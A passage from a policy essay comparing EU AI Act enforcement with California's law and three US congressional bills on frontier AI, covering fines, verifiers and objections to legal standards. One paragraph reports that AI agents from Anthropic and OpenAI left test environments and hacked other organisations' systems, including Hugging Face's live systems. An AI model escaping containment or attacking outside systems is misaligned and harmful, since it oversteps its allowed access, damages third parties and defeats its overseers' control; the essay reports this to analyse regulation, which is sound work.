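The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act rather than the Code. A company that refuses to sign, like Meta, has to show compliance some other way and can expect more questions. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This partly reverses the incentive that Hazel faced, since a company that promises more gets an easier time from its supervisor. (Once European standards bodies finish a formal standard, following that will carry more weight than following the Code, because the law will presume that the company complies.)

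The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it;
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

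Larch, the hypothetical developer in the earlier example, had sales of $10 billion and earned an extra $3 billion a year by cutting its safety work. At California's maximum fine per violation, the Attorney General would have to prove 3,000 violations a year to cancel that gain. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, a tenth of the gain. Withdrawal from the EU market is a bigger threat, because if a quarter of Larch's sales were there, a year's absence would cost it $2.5 billion. Fines still have some use beyond their amount, because a published finding that a company broke the law can lead to more lawsuits and lost customers.

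Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both had disclosed that their agents left test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models.

The companies have a serious argument that the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that happen before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think the exemption applies here. But it doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the attack on Hugging Face's live systems took place in such conditions, and OpenAI could reply that it never meant to run a test there. If the companies win, the EU will have strong powers over released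 models but much weaker ones before release, when the summer's worst incidents happened. California's law has lower fines but expressly covers models that a company uses only internally.

### The American bills of December 2026

New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws. The lawmakers behind those two laws and California's seem to think the laws aren't enough, because they asked companies to agree on an independently verified limit to the pace of development (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

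*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Stage in early December | Who would test models | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
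| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, published on 2 December | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | No model could go on release without approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan's new version of a July bill | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

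The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Models would have to meet government standards before a company used them internally as well as before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also avoid the antitrust problem with Amodei's plan to slow development.

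The bill's sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties and says the bill is built so that "Americans’ safety never depends on a company’s promise".

The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders available almost immediately, but most of its other duties would start only after 18 months. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continues, the length will grow about fourteenfold in 18 months (2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14). Some delay makes sense for standards that nobody has written yet, but it makes less sense for frameworks and incident reports, which large developers already produce for California. Congress could bring those duties into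 force within weeks.

With independent verifiers, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would not have to rely entirely on a small government office that has struggled to keep a director. But the Gujarat experiment suggests that verifiers will be too lenient if companies can choose and pay them. Government evaluators would avoid that problem, but Congress would have to pay them enough to turn down jobs at the companies they inspect. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff wrote in September that he preferred "truly independent monitors" inside the companies.

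The bills have changed quickly. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a leading Republican, both backed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden some state laws. Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state rules on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

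Developers are also trying to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. In a public outline in November, Amodei asked for considerably more, including government power to block risky training. Lawmakers would do well to hold the company to that outline.

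### Objections to legal standards

Laws are slow to change, and amending the AI Act takes even longer than writing the Code did. If Congress had fixed a hacking benchmark in law in 2025, companies might now be reporting perfect scores on a test that no longer measures anything. The best approach is to put the duty in the law and the test in a document that a regulator can revise, perhaps every three months, as Hassabis suggested for an industry body. Companies' experts could still help write the tests. This approach depends on the quality of the regulator, though, which could loosen a standard as quickly as it could tighten one. A law could require the regulator to publish evidence before loosening a standard.

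Legal duties can also cost small developers far more, relative to their sales, than large ones. Most legislators address this by adjusting the duties to the developer's size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July FRONTIER Act required transparency and incident reports from every developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also had to publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. These thresholds would exempt nearly every start-up from the framework and audit requirements.

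It would also exempt a laboratory that had raised billions but sold nothing, however dangerous its model. California's revenue test has the same weakness. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but a poor guide to how much harm its model could do. For the few small companies with very capable models, it would be better for the government to pay for the testing than to let them skip it.

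Companies also complain about having to satisfy many governments at once. One supporter of the July bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, welcomed its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". Much of this is less of a burden than it sounds, because a developer that reports every serious incident within five days for the EU will also meet California's fifteen-day limit, and one framework can cover the subjects on several lists. The laws truly conflict when one forbids what another requires, and Congress could settle those cases without cancelling everything else. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders in September not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

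Officials can misuse the power to block a model, which is the objection I would take most seriously if I were drafting one of these bills.
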